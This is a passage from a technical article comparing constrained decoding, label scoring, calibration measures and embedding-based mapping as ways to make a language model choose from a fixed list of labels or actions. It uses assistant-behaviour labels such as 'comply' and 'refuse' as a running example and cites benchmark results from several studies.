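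Other methods accept some error or extra computation. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) accept some distortion in exchange for less resampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a series of samples whose distribution gradually approaches the target.

None of this machinery is necessary for a short closed set. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) points out that when a grammar allows a finite number of outputs, software can calculate the correction exactly. For six entries, it can compute each entry's full probability, as label scoring does. Another exact method is to let the model write freely and discard its answers until one is on the list. In the two-entry example, 23% of free answers are on the list, so this takes a little over four attempts on average.

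Even an exact correction ignores meaning. Park and colleagues' target counts only the exact wording of the entries, so it leaves out the probability of every paraphrase. Suppose that the model's other continuations of "ask" had been "ask which language they need". That is also a request for clarification, so the 60% from masking would be closer than the corrected 13% to the total probability the model gives to asking for clarification.

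Listing the entries in the prompt reduces both problems, because the model then puts more of its probability on the permitted wording. If "for clarification" had a probability of 0.95 after "ask" instead of 0.10, the exact share would be 59%, almost the same as the 60% under masking.

The prompt and the mask should also use the same words. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their film-review test with a mask that allowed only ten other words, such as "Good" and "Disappointing", while the prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative". Accuracy was 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points lower than when the mask allowed the two words in the prompt.

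### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether restricting a model's output makes its answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML, and reported a significant decline in reasoning under the format restrictions. *When Format Constraints Hurt LLMs* (neatguycoding, 2026), a blog post about an interview with Tam, notes that the same techniques often lowered scores on reasoning tasks but raised them on classification. Choosing one of six labels is a classification task, so the study gives some support for restricting output here, although it is best known for the case against restrictions.

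*Say What You Mean* (Kurt, November 2024) disputed the three sets of evaluations behind the claim. Kurt was writing for .txt, which develops Outlines and so has an interest in the outcome. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo found the reply convincing for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Castillo takes it to show that poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a second model to extract answers caused most of the reported decline, but still thinks that structured output can hurt performance.

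Much of the disagreement comes from studies that change both the prompt and, through masking, the tokens the model can produce. If a study compares a free-form prompt without masking to a JSON prompt with masking, its results don't show whether the JSON request or the masking lowered the score.

Nguyen and colleagues separated the two by keeping the prompt and the requested format the same with and without masking. They distinguish three types of constraint:

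- A **format constraint** fixes the layout, for example a JSON object with an answer field that can hold any text.
- A **validity constraint** also limits what the answer can be. A closed set of labels is a constraint of this type.
- A **reasoning constraint** dictates part of the reasoning, for example by making the model begin with "Let's think step by step".

They used eleven open models released between 2024 and 2026. Ten of them, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, solved the tasks, and a 32-billion-parameter model extracted answers in one of the set-ups. In the Last Letter task, a model reads four names and joins their last letters. The validity constraint required exactly four letters. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models, which reasoned freely and then gave the answer in JSON:

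| Model | No masking | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

The format constraint changed little for most models because their answers already had the right layout. The validity constraint improved every result in the table, by up to 17.4 percentage points for Llama3-8B. The largest model gained only 1.0 point.

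Some of these gains come from fixing formatting. One model gave the right letters with spaces between them, "h e n e", and masking produced "hene", but a line of code that deletes spaces would have done the same. In another case, the model identified the letters a, a, d and y but answered "aaday". Masking produced "aady", which simple cleaning could not have done reliably.

Strict scoring makes other gains look larger than they would be in practice. When Gemma2-9B had to reason inside a JSON object on the school mathematics problems, it scored 0% without masking and 86.7% with masking. Only 0.2% of its unmasked answers met the format. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as a failure if the model wraps it in code-block markers or writes its reasoning before the JSON. Software that ignored this extra text would presumably have recovered many of these answers.

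The Last Letter results also show that a decline like the one Tam and colleagues reported can come from reasoning inside JSON rather than from masking. With masking on, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside a JSON object and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Without masking, it scored 0% and 53.6%, so masking raised the score in both cases. Stronger models lost much less from reasoning inside JSON. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% inside JSON and 95.7% after free reasoning, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON.

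### What the proof establishes

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer rests on one formula. If y\* is the right answer and has T tokens, then

P_mask(y\*) = P(y\*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot lower a probability. In the contract case, the probability of "comply in part" rises from 0.38 to 0.49.

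The proof also holds in the two-entry example, where masking seemed to do harm. Masking raises the probability of "refuse" from 0.20 to 0.40 and of "ask for clarification" from 0.03 to 0.60, so a correct answer becomes more likely whichever entry is right. The extra probability comes from the 77% of free answers that are off the list, all of which are counted as wrong in the proof.

If "refuse" is right, masking succeeds in 40% of runs, compared with 20% for a single free attempt and 87% for a system that retries until it gets an answer on the list. The proof shows only that masking is at least as good as one free attempt under strict scoring. It does not compare masking with retrying, label scoring or matching the free answer by meaning.

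The proof requires the right answer to be on the list. It also assumes that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay fixed, so it does not cover a switch from free reasoning to reasoning inside JSON.

The proof concerns average accuracy under sampling, but Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding for every task except the competition mathematics problems. For greedy decoding, a simpler argument shows only that masking preserves answers that were already correct and on the list, provided that the tree includes the same token split. Each token in such an answer was the most probable one at its step, and the mask allows all of them, so masked greedy decoding produces the same answer.

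This argument does not cover cases where the free answer would have been off the list, which are the cases masking is for. *GrammarRL* (2026) suggests that masked greedy decoding often leaves room for improvement. It trains a model by trial and error to suit a particular grammar, without labelled answers. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this raised the scores of masked greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points.

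The experiments also have little to do with behaviour labels. Each problem has one correct answer, either four letters or a whole number, and a mask can enforce that form. A mask cannot choose between two refusal labels when both have a valid form but only one fits. Apart from the small test on film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues did not study classification.

Some indirect evidence suggests that masking changes little for lists of actions. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) compared 100 open models by the probabilities they gave to recorded actions in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. Recalculating these probabilities with a grammar that restricted the format of the actions hardly changed the models' positions relative to one another. However, the comparison subtracts each model's average, so it would miss a change that affected all of a model's actions equally.

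### Reasoning before the restricted answer

If masking starts at the first token, the model has to choose an entry before it can write any reasoning about the case. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so written reasoning gives it intermediate results to work from. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that restricting a model to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning beforehand, reduces what it can compute.

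Reasoning before the answer also reduces the distortion that masking causes. In the two-entry example, suppose the model first writes that the user needs an official certificate and that it cannot issue one. The first token of the answer might then be "refuse" with probability 0.90 and "ask" with probability 0.02. With masking, the model would then choose "refuse" in 98% of runs instead of 40%.

Software can combine free reasoning with a restricted answer in several ways. In the set-up used for the Last Letter table, the model writes freely until it produces its end token or reaches a length limit. The software then turns masking on and has the model continue with the answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens per response. Another option is to pass the reasoning to a second model that writes only the restricted answer, but this nearly doubles the number of tokens to process.

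A third option is a JSON object with separate fields for the reasoning and the label. The reasoning field has to come first, because otherwise the model can only justify a label it has already chosen. Small models may also reason less well inside JSON. On the school mathematics problems, with masking on, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4% inside JSON and 75.8% after free reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the scores were 91.9% and 93.9%. Nguyen and colleagues turned off the models' built-in thinking modes, so the difference may be smaller for models that reason before the visible answer.

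Dictating how a model reasons is riskier than letting it reason. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", Qwen3.5-27B improved from 81.9% to 84.3% on competition mathematics, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. Çelebi and Penczynski found that reasoning did not help GPT 5.4 with labels when it had only a one-line description to work from.

When the entries describe behaviour, keeping the model's free reasoning also lets a reviewer or a second program check the chosen entry against it. Masking alone leaves no free output for this comparison. If the model writes that the assistant translated the contract and declined to certify it, and then outputs "comply", they can spot the mismatch.

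## Scoring every entry and taking the best

In label scoring, the software appends each entry separately to the prompt, reads the probability the model gives to each of the entry's tokens, and combines these probabilities into a score. It only has to process the prompt once, because it can reuse that computation for every entry. If the entries are in a prefix tree, it can also reuse the computation for any opening tokens that entries share.

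Label scoring compares whole entries, so it can avoid the error that masking caused in the earlier two-entry example. It picks "refuse", which has an overall probability of 0.20, over "ask for clarification", which has 0.03.

The prompt should still show the model the whole list, because an entry such as "other" only makes sense alongside the alternatives. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) scored options with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, showing it all of them at once. It answered 81.4% of 231 public test questions correctly, compared with 76.2% for a tool that used the same model but asked about each option in a separate prompt.

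### Four ways to calculate a score

Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The log-probability of a token is 0 if the model is certain of it, and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. For an entry y with n tokens, let ℓᵢ be the log-probability of its i-th token, given the prompt and the entry's earlier tokens. The simplest score is the total log-likelihood:

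s_total(y) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

This is the logarithm of the model's probability for the whole entry. Each extra token can only lower it, so long entries may be at a disadvantage. Length normalisation divides by the number of tokens, which gives the mean per token:

s_mean(y) = s_total(y) / n

A gentler correction comes from Google's machine translation system of 2016:

s_Google(y) = s_total(y) / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.6

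This divides the total for a ten-token entry by 1.73 instead of 10.

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, propose another method, decision-only scoring. It counts only the tokens at which the prefix tree offers a choice:

s_decision(y) = sum of ℓᵢ over the positions where more than one token could come next

Software can also divide this sum by the number of decision tokens, or apply the Google penalty to that number.

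Suppose that a list contains only "comply", which is one token with a log-probability of −1.2, and "ask for clarification", which is three tokens with a total of −2.0. The first of the three, "ask", accounts for −1.5 of that total. The methods then disagree:

| Method | comply | ask for clarification | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | −1.2 | −2.0 | comply |
| Mean per token | −1.2 | −2.0 / 3 = −0.67 | ask for clarification |
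| Google penalty | −1.2 / 1 = −1.2 | −2.0 / 1.19 = −1.68 | comply |
| Decision-only | −1.2 | −1.5 | comply |

The mean favours the longer entry because "for clarification" is easy to predict after "ask". Those two tokens lower the total by only 0.5 but triple the token count it is divided by. Decision-only scoring ignores them because no other entry begins with "ask".

To turn the scores into shares that add up to 1, the software takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum:

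share(y) = exp(s(y)) / (sum of exp(s(y′)) over all entries y′)

"Comply" gets a 69% share with the total and 57% with decision-only scoring. The winning entry's share serves as the model's confidence in it, but a high share doesn't mean the model was likely to write that entry. If two entries have probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001, the first gets a 90% share, although the model would almost always have written something else.

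With the total log-likelihood, these shares match the target that Park and colleagues set for grammar-aligned decoding. Decision-only scoring can repeat masking's error. In the "refuse" example, it compares 0.30 for "ask" with 0.20 for "refuse" but ignores the probability of only 0.10 for "for clarification", so it picks the wrong entry. The per-token mean also picks the wrong entry.

When one entry is the beginning of another, as with "comply" and "comply in part", the score must include the token that ends the answer. Without it, "comply in part" could never beat "comply" on total log-likelihood, because both start with the same token and the two extra tokens can only lower the total. Cook and Song calculate the probability of ending the answer after each label and store it in their prefix tree.

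### SayCan and scores for actions

Scoring gives a number for every entry, and software can combine these numbers with other information. SayCan, a robot system that Google researchers presented in 2022, was an early example. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". A language model scored each description as the next step in carrying out the user's instruction. The language model could not see the room, so another model estimated from the robot's situation how likely each skill was to succeed. SayCan multiplied the two:

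score(skill) = P(description | instruction and steps so far) × P(success | skill and current situation)

In an invented example, a user has spilled a drink. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. No sponge is in view, so their chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying each action's two numbers gives 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. It then adds that step to the text and scores the whole list again.

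The same approach could work for an assistant that must choose one of the six entries before it replies. If the assistant has no tool for certifying translations, a program could multiply the score for "comply" by its chance of success, which would be close to zero. But the chance of success doesn't measure whether an action is allowed.

### Synonyms that split the probability

A model can give one meaning the highest total probability but split that probability among several wordings. Suppose it gives "comply" 0.20, "refuse" 0.15, "decline" 0.12 and "turn down" 0.10. The three wordings for refusing total 0.37, but if the list contains only "comply" and "refuse", "comply" scores higher. Holtzman and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it surface form competition.

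Their remedy is to divide each entry's probability by its probability without the input:

corrected score = P(entry | prompt with the input) / P(entry | end of the prompt alone)

When a film review is followed by the words "It was", the software compares the probability of "great" after the whole text with its probability after "It was" alone, so a wording that is rare everywhere is no longer at a disadvantage. Another remedy is to add the probabilities of an entry and its synonyms.

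*kNN-Prompt* (Shi, Michael and colleagues, 2022) tested both remedies on nine classification tasks with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Average accuracy was 56.2% with plain scoring, 65.0% with the division, 63.4% with pooled synonyms and 67.1% with both. The division helped most on sentiment. It raised accuracy from 55.3% to 76.5% on one set of film reviews, but lowered it from 67.4% to 65.1% on news topics.

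Dividing by the baseline helped much less once the prompt showed the model what answers to give. On another set of film reviews, adding four labelled examples to the prompt raised plain scoring's accuracy from 54.6% to 78.2%. With those examples, dividing by the baseline lowered accuracy slightly, to 76.3%.

When the prompt lists the options, current models leave little probability for synonyms. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) labelled the options A, B, C and so on, and measured how much of the next-token probability went to those letters. The share was 99.99% for Gemma 4 31B and above 99.4% on average for every model they tested.

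Entries with similar meanings can still split probability between them. Suppose "comply in part" gets 0.42, "refuse as not permitted" 0.30 and "refuse as not able" 0.28. "Comply in part" has the highest score, although the two refusals total 0.58. If the main question is whether the assistant refused, the software should add the probabilities of the two refusal entries before comparing them with the rest.

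### Labels the model favours in advance

Models also assign some labels a higher probability regardless of the input. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) measured this bias with a blank input and corrected for it. Suppose a model gives "comply" a probability of 0.60 and "refuse" 0.10 for a blank exchange, then 0.50 and 0.30 for a real one. Dividing the real values by the blank ones yields 0.83 for "comply" and 3.0 for "refuse", so the correction changes the label from "comply" to "refuse".

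The correction can also go too far. A preference for "comply" may partly reflect that assistants comply with most requests, and dividing it out discards that information. A sample of labelled replies would show whether the model overuses an entry.

Another method, *Gen-Z* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024), scores how likely the input is given each label, instead of how likely each label is given the input. The input has the same length for every label, so this also avoids the problem of length normalisation.

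Researchers were still proposing corrections for this distortion in 2025, and Li and Wagle showed how training can create it. When they trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen model only on recognising what customers wanted, it became much more likely to answer "yes" to yes/no questions and less likely to choose fallback options. Its accuracy on the 231 questions fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. Adding reasoning tasks and longer texts to the training data recovered most of the loss. If a list ends in "other", a model trained only on recognising what customers want might assign unusual replies to one of the named entries instead.

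Models may also favour certain positions in the list, which could explain why reversing the entries changed predictions in the test by He and colleagues. Li and Wagle shuffle the options during training to reduce this effect, as do Geuter and colleagues. Without training, software can score the list in several orders and average the results, but each order needs another pass over the prompt.

### A first token that disagrees with the answer

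A common shortcut is to score only the first token of the reply, for example by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C". This can go wrong if the model would normally begin with something like "Sure" or "The answer is". The letters then share a small remaining probability, and the most probable one may not be the one the model would eventually have given. *My Answer is C* (Wang et al., 2024) reported such mismatches in models trained to follow instructions.

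Writing the start of the model's reply helps to make the next token the answer. Li and Wagle begin the reply with "Best answer: [" and score the continuations "1]", "2]" and so on. With the closing bracket, no option is the beginning of another, so the method can handle more options than there are letters. Turning off the model's thinking mode and using its chat template also help it to answer immediately.

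The high probabilities that Geuter and colleagues measured suggest that models now rarely begin with an unexpected introduction when the prompt asks for a letter. Li and Wagle found that scored and written answers were equally accurate on the 231 questions, at 81.4% for the four-billion-parameter model and 56.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. However, the written answers also began with "Best answer: [", so the comparison could not show whether a model would have started differently without that opening.

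A model's immediate answer can also differ from the one it reaches after reasoning. Li and Wagle let the larger of their two models reason before scoring the options. Up to 256 tokens of reasoning made no significant difference, because the model began by restating the task. With up to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose to 94.8%, and the scored answer consistently matched the conclusion of the reasoning. Better scoring could not have produced this gain, because the model had not worked out the answer before reasoning.

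### Which scores are worth trusting

Cook and Song compared 30 ways of getting a label from a model, many of which also produced a confidence score. They used eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and five English datasets:

- FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim (3 labels)
- SST-5, which rates the sentiment of film reviews (5 labels)
- 20 Newsgroups, which sorts forum posts by topic (20 labels)
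- Banking77, which identifies what a bank customer wants (77 labels)
- CLINC150, which does the same for requests to a virtual assistant (151 labels, including one for requests outside the list)

The models had no worked examples and did not reason before answering. In some methods, they gave their confidence as a percentage or on a five-step scale from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident". Another method drew ten answers at random from the model and used the share of the most common one as the confidence. In P(True), the model labelled its own answer true or false, and the probability of "True" was the confidence.

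A useful confidence score should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and AUROC measures how often it is. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is a different property. Among answers with a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

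ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

A lower ECE is better. A model that is right 72% of the time and always reports a confidence of 72% has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5, because the confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes.

The table gives averages over the five datasets and nine of the models. It leaves out the two small Llama models, which had much lower accuracy.

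| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free output, no confidence | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Free output, ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Free output, then P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| JSON, percentage after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| JSON, five-step scale after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Total log-likelihood | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Mean per token | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.213 |
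| Google penalty | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.208 |
| Decision-only total | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Decision-only mean | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 |
| Letter codes, scored | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |

Scoring full labels made no difference to average accuracy, so the reason to use it is the confidence scores it provides. These separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence or sampling did. P(True) came close, but it takes a second pass and evaluates only the chosen label, so it doesn't show which entry ranked second.

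The four formulas also performed almost equally well here, even though they can disagree on a made-up example. The prompts listed the labels, so the tokens after a choice were probably easy to predict. Length normalisation was riskier when the models answered in JSON, where Gemma 4 E4B averaged 50.8% accuracy with the per-token mean and 71.3% when the mean covered only the decision tokens. The total log-likelihood can serve as a simple default.

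Decision-only scoring matters most for long lists. With the Gemma 4 tokeniser, it reduced decoding steps by 96% on Banking77, 92% on CLINC150 and 88% on 20 Newsgroups. The time saved will differ from these percentages because each step has other overhead.

Stated confidence on the five-step scale had the best average calibration but a poor AUROC. Calibration is the easier problem to fix. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities, with T fitted to a small set of labelled cases. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change the ranking of the entries for each case. Geuter and colleagues needed a T of 6.0 for Gemma 4 31B on multiple-choice questions. With two options, a T of 6.0 lowers a confidence of 99% to about 68%.

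Anyone who read this model's uncorrected score of 0.99 as near-certainty would therefore have been badly misled. How to use scores to reject doubtful answers is a separate decision, but it depends on this kind of calibration.

None of the five datasets involves classifying what an assistant did or why it refused. SST-5 comes closest to reproducing one difficulty of the six-entry list, because its labels "very positive" and "very negative" start with the same word, as the two refusals do. Cook and Song also used only one prompt per combination of method and dataset, so small differences between methods may not hold for other prompts.

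### Letter codes

Replacing each label with a one-token code makes scoring faster, since one step gives the probability of every option. The prompt contains a key such as "A (comply), B (comply in part)", and the software compares the probabilities of the codes. The codes are all the same length, so length doesn't bias the comparison.

Cook and Song found that scoring codes instead of full labels reduced average accuracy by three to six percentage points, depending on the output format. AUROC hardly changed, so the confidence scores remained useful for finding errors. Most of the loss came from smaller models. In plain text, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 54.5% for Gemma 4 E2B, but only from 80.1% to 79.5% for Gemma 4 31B.

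Small models may have trouble tracking which code belongs to which label. For a list of six short entries, full labels take little extra time, so codes are mainly worth considering for heavy traffic and a large model. Numbers appear to work about as well as letters. In a test by Geuter and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B scored 80.5 with numbered options and 79.6 with letters, on a scale that combines accuracy and calibration.

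### Masked and free answers compared

Cook and Song also checked how often masking changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. Both versions used greedy decoding. On Banking77, masking corrected 1.66% of the plain-text answers from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, and spoiled 11.59%. The table gives the net change in accuracy from masking, in percentage points, for plain-text answers from five of the models:

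| Model | Banking77 | CLINC150 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −9.93 | −3.07 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.16 | +0.74 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | +0.13 | −2.47 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The smallest model lost accuracy on all three datasets, while the largest Gemma was practically unaffected. Size is not the only factor, because Llama 3.2 3B gained slightly on all three.

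These losses are consistent with the argument that masked greedy decoding preserves any correct answer that is already on the list, because Cook and Song, unlike Nguyen and colleagues, also accept free answers that break the format. They search the plain text for a label, so "Answer: lost card" counts, as does a label in a bulleted list. Masking forces the model to start with the label, and a small model may then choose a different one.

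The effects were larger with JSON. On SST-5, masking changed 11.22% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers from wrong to right and 24.75% from right to wrong. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 1.49% and 0.81%. In the masked version, the software also wrote the beginning of the JSON object for the model, so masking may not account for the whole difference.

These results suggest that, with a large current model and a clear list, using masking instead of a forgiving parser will rarely change the label. With a model of one or two billion parameters, both are worth testing on a few hundred labelled cases.

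### Models built to return a distribution

Some models now offer only label scoring. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. A program sends Jev some information, a question and the permitted answers, and receives a probability for each answer. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a program that asks Jev whether a customer wants a refund. If Jev's confidence is above, say, 85%, the program then asks which method the customer prefers, with "refund", "store credit" and "unclear" as the options.

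In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) attributes Jev's abilities to a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. He claims that Jev matches existing language models on quick decisions, is about a hundred times faster and more efficient, and "can't" hallucinate. These are the company's own claims, and it has not published Jev's weights or training recipe.

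The claim about hallucination is true only in that Jev cannot invent an entry. It can still misclassify, as Tom's Hardware notes, and may answer the literal wording of a question instead of its meaning. Answering literally would be a serious weakness when labelling replies such as "I cannot certify this" in the contract case. According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, TypeSafe itself warns that Jev does not count reliably and loses accuracy on questions with several steps or a lot of irrelevant information.

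Independent tests suggest that ordinary open models can do much the same job as Jev. On Cook and Song's five datasets, Jev had an accuracy of 78.8%, an AUROC of 0.801 and an ECE of 0.086. Gemma 4 31B, with JSON output and the Google penalty on decision tokens, was slightly more accurate at 80.2%, but its AUROC was 0.775 and its ECE 0.190. With one scoring method, Qwen3.5 9B was better calibrated than Jev, with an ECE of 0.053, but its accuracy was only 75.1%. Cook and Song picked these combinations from hundreds after seeing the results, which favours the open models.

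Geuter and colleagues built a test of 2,352 decisions and scored each system by averaging its calibration and its accuracy corrected for guessing. Jev scored 80.1. Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 with letter codes and temperature scaling but no further training, and temperature scaling accounted for 6.7 of those points.

They then trained Gemma on 261,561 example decisions, which raised its score to 89.0. The improvement on other tasks is probably smaller, because they had used the same test to choose some of the training settings, and about a tenth of the training examples came from code that also generated some of the test questions. On seven other public datasets, Gemma's average accuracy was 88.4% before training and 88.2% after, compared with 88.0% for Jev. On six benchmarks that mostly test general knowledge, Jev scored 92.9% and the trained model scored 89.5%.

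Li and Wagle also found that training mainly helped small models and tasks similar to the training data. It raised the accuracy of their 0.6-billion-parameter model on Banking77 from 22.2% to 60.5%. For the four-billion-parameter model, the best training method added only six correct answers on the 231 public questions. Training a model to make decisions could also damage its ability to write. One version, trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model, added stray text after its answer in 69 of the 231 cases.

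Someone with a short list can therefore start with an untrained open model, score the full labels and fit a temperature on a labelled sample. For difficult cases, letting the model reason may help more than further training. Geuter and colleagues had their system write brief reasoning whenever its confidence in its first answer fell below a threshold. Reasoning on 16.5% of the questions raised the trained Gemma's score from 89.0 to 92.5. Reasoning on half of them raised it to 94.1, but increased the average time per decision from 58 milliseconds to about two seconds.

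## Mapping free text to the nearest entry

Masking and label scoring both work on the model's token probabilities. Nearest-neighbour mapping can work from the finished text alone, in five steps:

1. Embed every entry on the list and store the vectors. The software does this once and repeats it only for entries that change.
2. Let the model write its free output.
3. Embed that output with the same embedding model.
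4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the output and every entry, and find the highest.
5. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold, return that entry. Otherwise use a fallback, such as asking the model again, passing the case to a person or running a safe default.

For a free output o, an embedding function f and a threshold τ, the rule is

best(o) = the entry y with the highest cos(f(o), f(y))

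accept best(o) if cos(f(o), f(best(o))) ≥ τ

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model describes the contract reply as "The assistant did half of what the user wanted". If "comply in part" has a similarity of 0.62 and "comply" has 0.51, the software returns "comply in part". If the model had written "The user forgot to attach the contract", the highest similarity might be 0.33, which is below the threshold, so the software would use the fallback.

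The software should skip the entry "other" in the comparison and return it when none of the remaining entries reaches the threshold. The embedding of "other" represents the word itself, not all the behaviour that the remaining entries leave out, so few outputs will be close to it.

Some systems use a dot product or a straight-line distance instead of the cosine. If every vector has length 1, all three measures pick the same entry, because the dot product equals the cosine and the squared distance between two vectors is 2 − 2 × cosine.

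What the software embeds matters more. Most of the words in the contract exchange are about contracts and translation, which none of the six entries mention, so an embedding of the whole exchange would mainly reflect those subjects. A short description of what the assistant did is easier to compare with a list of behaviours. An entry can also have several vectors, one for its definition and others for typical phrases such as "I have no access to your calendar". The software then finds the nearest vector and returns its entry.

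### When to use it

The method suits lists that are too long for a prompt, and hosted models whose provider doesn't reveal token probabilities or support masking with a fixed list. *Biomedical Text Normalization through Generative Modeling* describes giving GPT-4 a complete list of 106 or 750 standard medical terms with each request, but leaving out a set of 5,300 terms because of the cost. Embeddings scale much better. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, comparing one output with 50,000 entries takes about 51 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

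Another reason is to leave the model's wording free, as in the game with 378 behaviours.

Nearest-neighbour mapping can also correct outputs that are close to a permitted entry but don't match it exactly. *Prompt Tuned Embedding Classification for Industry Sector Allocation* (Buchner, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes "Healthcare Software" when the investment firm's list has "Healthcare IT".

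With six entries and an open model, label scoring is usually better because the language model scores the entries with the whole case in its context, while the embedding model's input is only the short text to be matched.

### Turning plans into permitted steps

Using this method for lists of actions goes back to *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022). Huang and colleagues used VirtualHome, a simulated household in which a character can perform 42 basic actions, such as "walk to" and "open". Combining these with the objects they apply to gives 47,522 permitted steps. The researchers gave a language model an example plan for one task and the name of another, such as "Brush teeth", and had it write a plan for the second.

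The free-text plans were often sensible, but the simulator could run few of them. "I first walk to the bedroom" has the wrong form for a step, "microwave the chocolate milk" uses words the simulator doesn't recognise, and "open TV" should be "switch on TV".

To fix this, Huang and colleagues built the plan one step at a time:

1. The language model writes one or more candidate phrases for the next step.
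2. An embedding model, Sentence-RoBERTa, compares each candidate with all 47,522 permitted steps.
3. The software scores each pair of candidate a and permitted step e.
4. The permitted step with the highest score goes into the plan. It also goes into the prompt, in place of the model's own wording, and the model continues from there.
5. The plan ends when more than half of the candidates are empty or the highest score is below a threshold.

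The score adds the language model's own confidence to the similarity:

score(a, e) = cos(f(a), f(e)) + β × P(a)

P(a) is the mean log-probability per token of the candidate phrase, and β was 0.3. Suppose the model writes "microwave the milk" with a mean log-probability of −0.4, and the closest permitted step has a cosine similarity of 0.70. It also writes "put milk in microwave" with a mean log-probability of −1.4, and the closest permitted step has a cosine similarity of 0.85. Adding βP(a) to each cosine gives 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58 for the first phrase and 0.85 − 0.42 = 0.43 for the second, so the software uses the first phrase's match, although the second phrase's match is closer.

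If the model writes only one candidate, P(a) is the same for every permitted step, so it affects whether the plan ends but not which step is chosen. The formula needs probabilities only for the phrases the model wrote, not for all 47,522 steps. If a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the software can drop P(a).

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 88 tasks in seven simulated homes. Executability is the share of plans the simulator could run. A plan runs only if every step is permitted and possible at that point. For example, the character must open the fridge before taking out the milk. Ten people judged correctness, which is whether each plan would complete its task.

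| Plans | Executability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, free | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3 175B, mapped | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Codex 12B, free | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| Codex 12B, mapped | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| Written by people | 100.00% | 70.05% |

Every mapped step is on the list, so the mapped plans that still failed must have contained steps that were impossible at that point.

The size of the drop in correctness is uncertain. GPT-3's score fell by 11.7 percentage points, but the two scores being compared have standard errors of 6.4 and 8.4 points. Codex's score fell by a similar amount, 10.0 points, and Huang and colleagues identified errors that would explain a real drop.

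Compound instructions caused some of the errors, because the embedding model was poor at matching a phrase such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" to a single short step. The 42 permitted actions don't include "brush", so no permitted step has quite the right meaning. One mapped plan for brushing teeth has the character find the toothbrush, turn to it, point at it and wash it. Another, for picking up toys, ends with "Wash toy". These steps are all valid, but the plans don't do what the user wanted.

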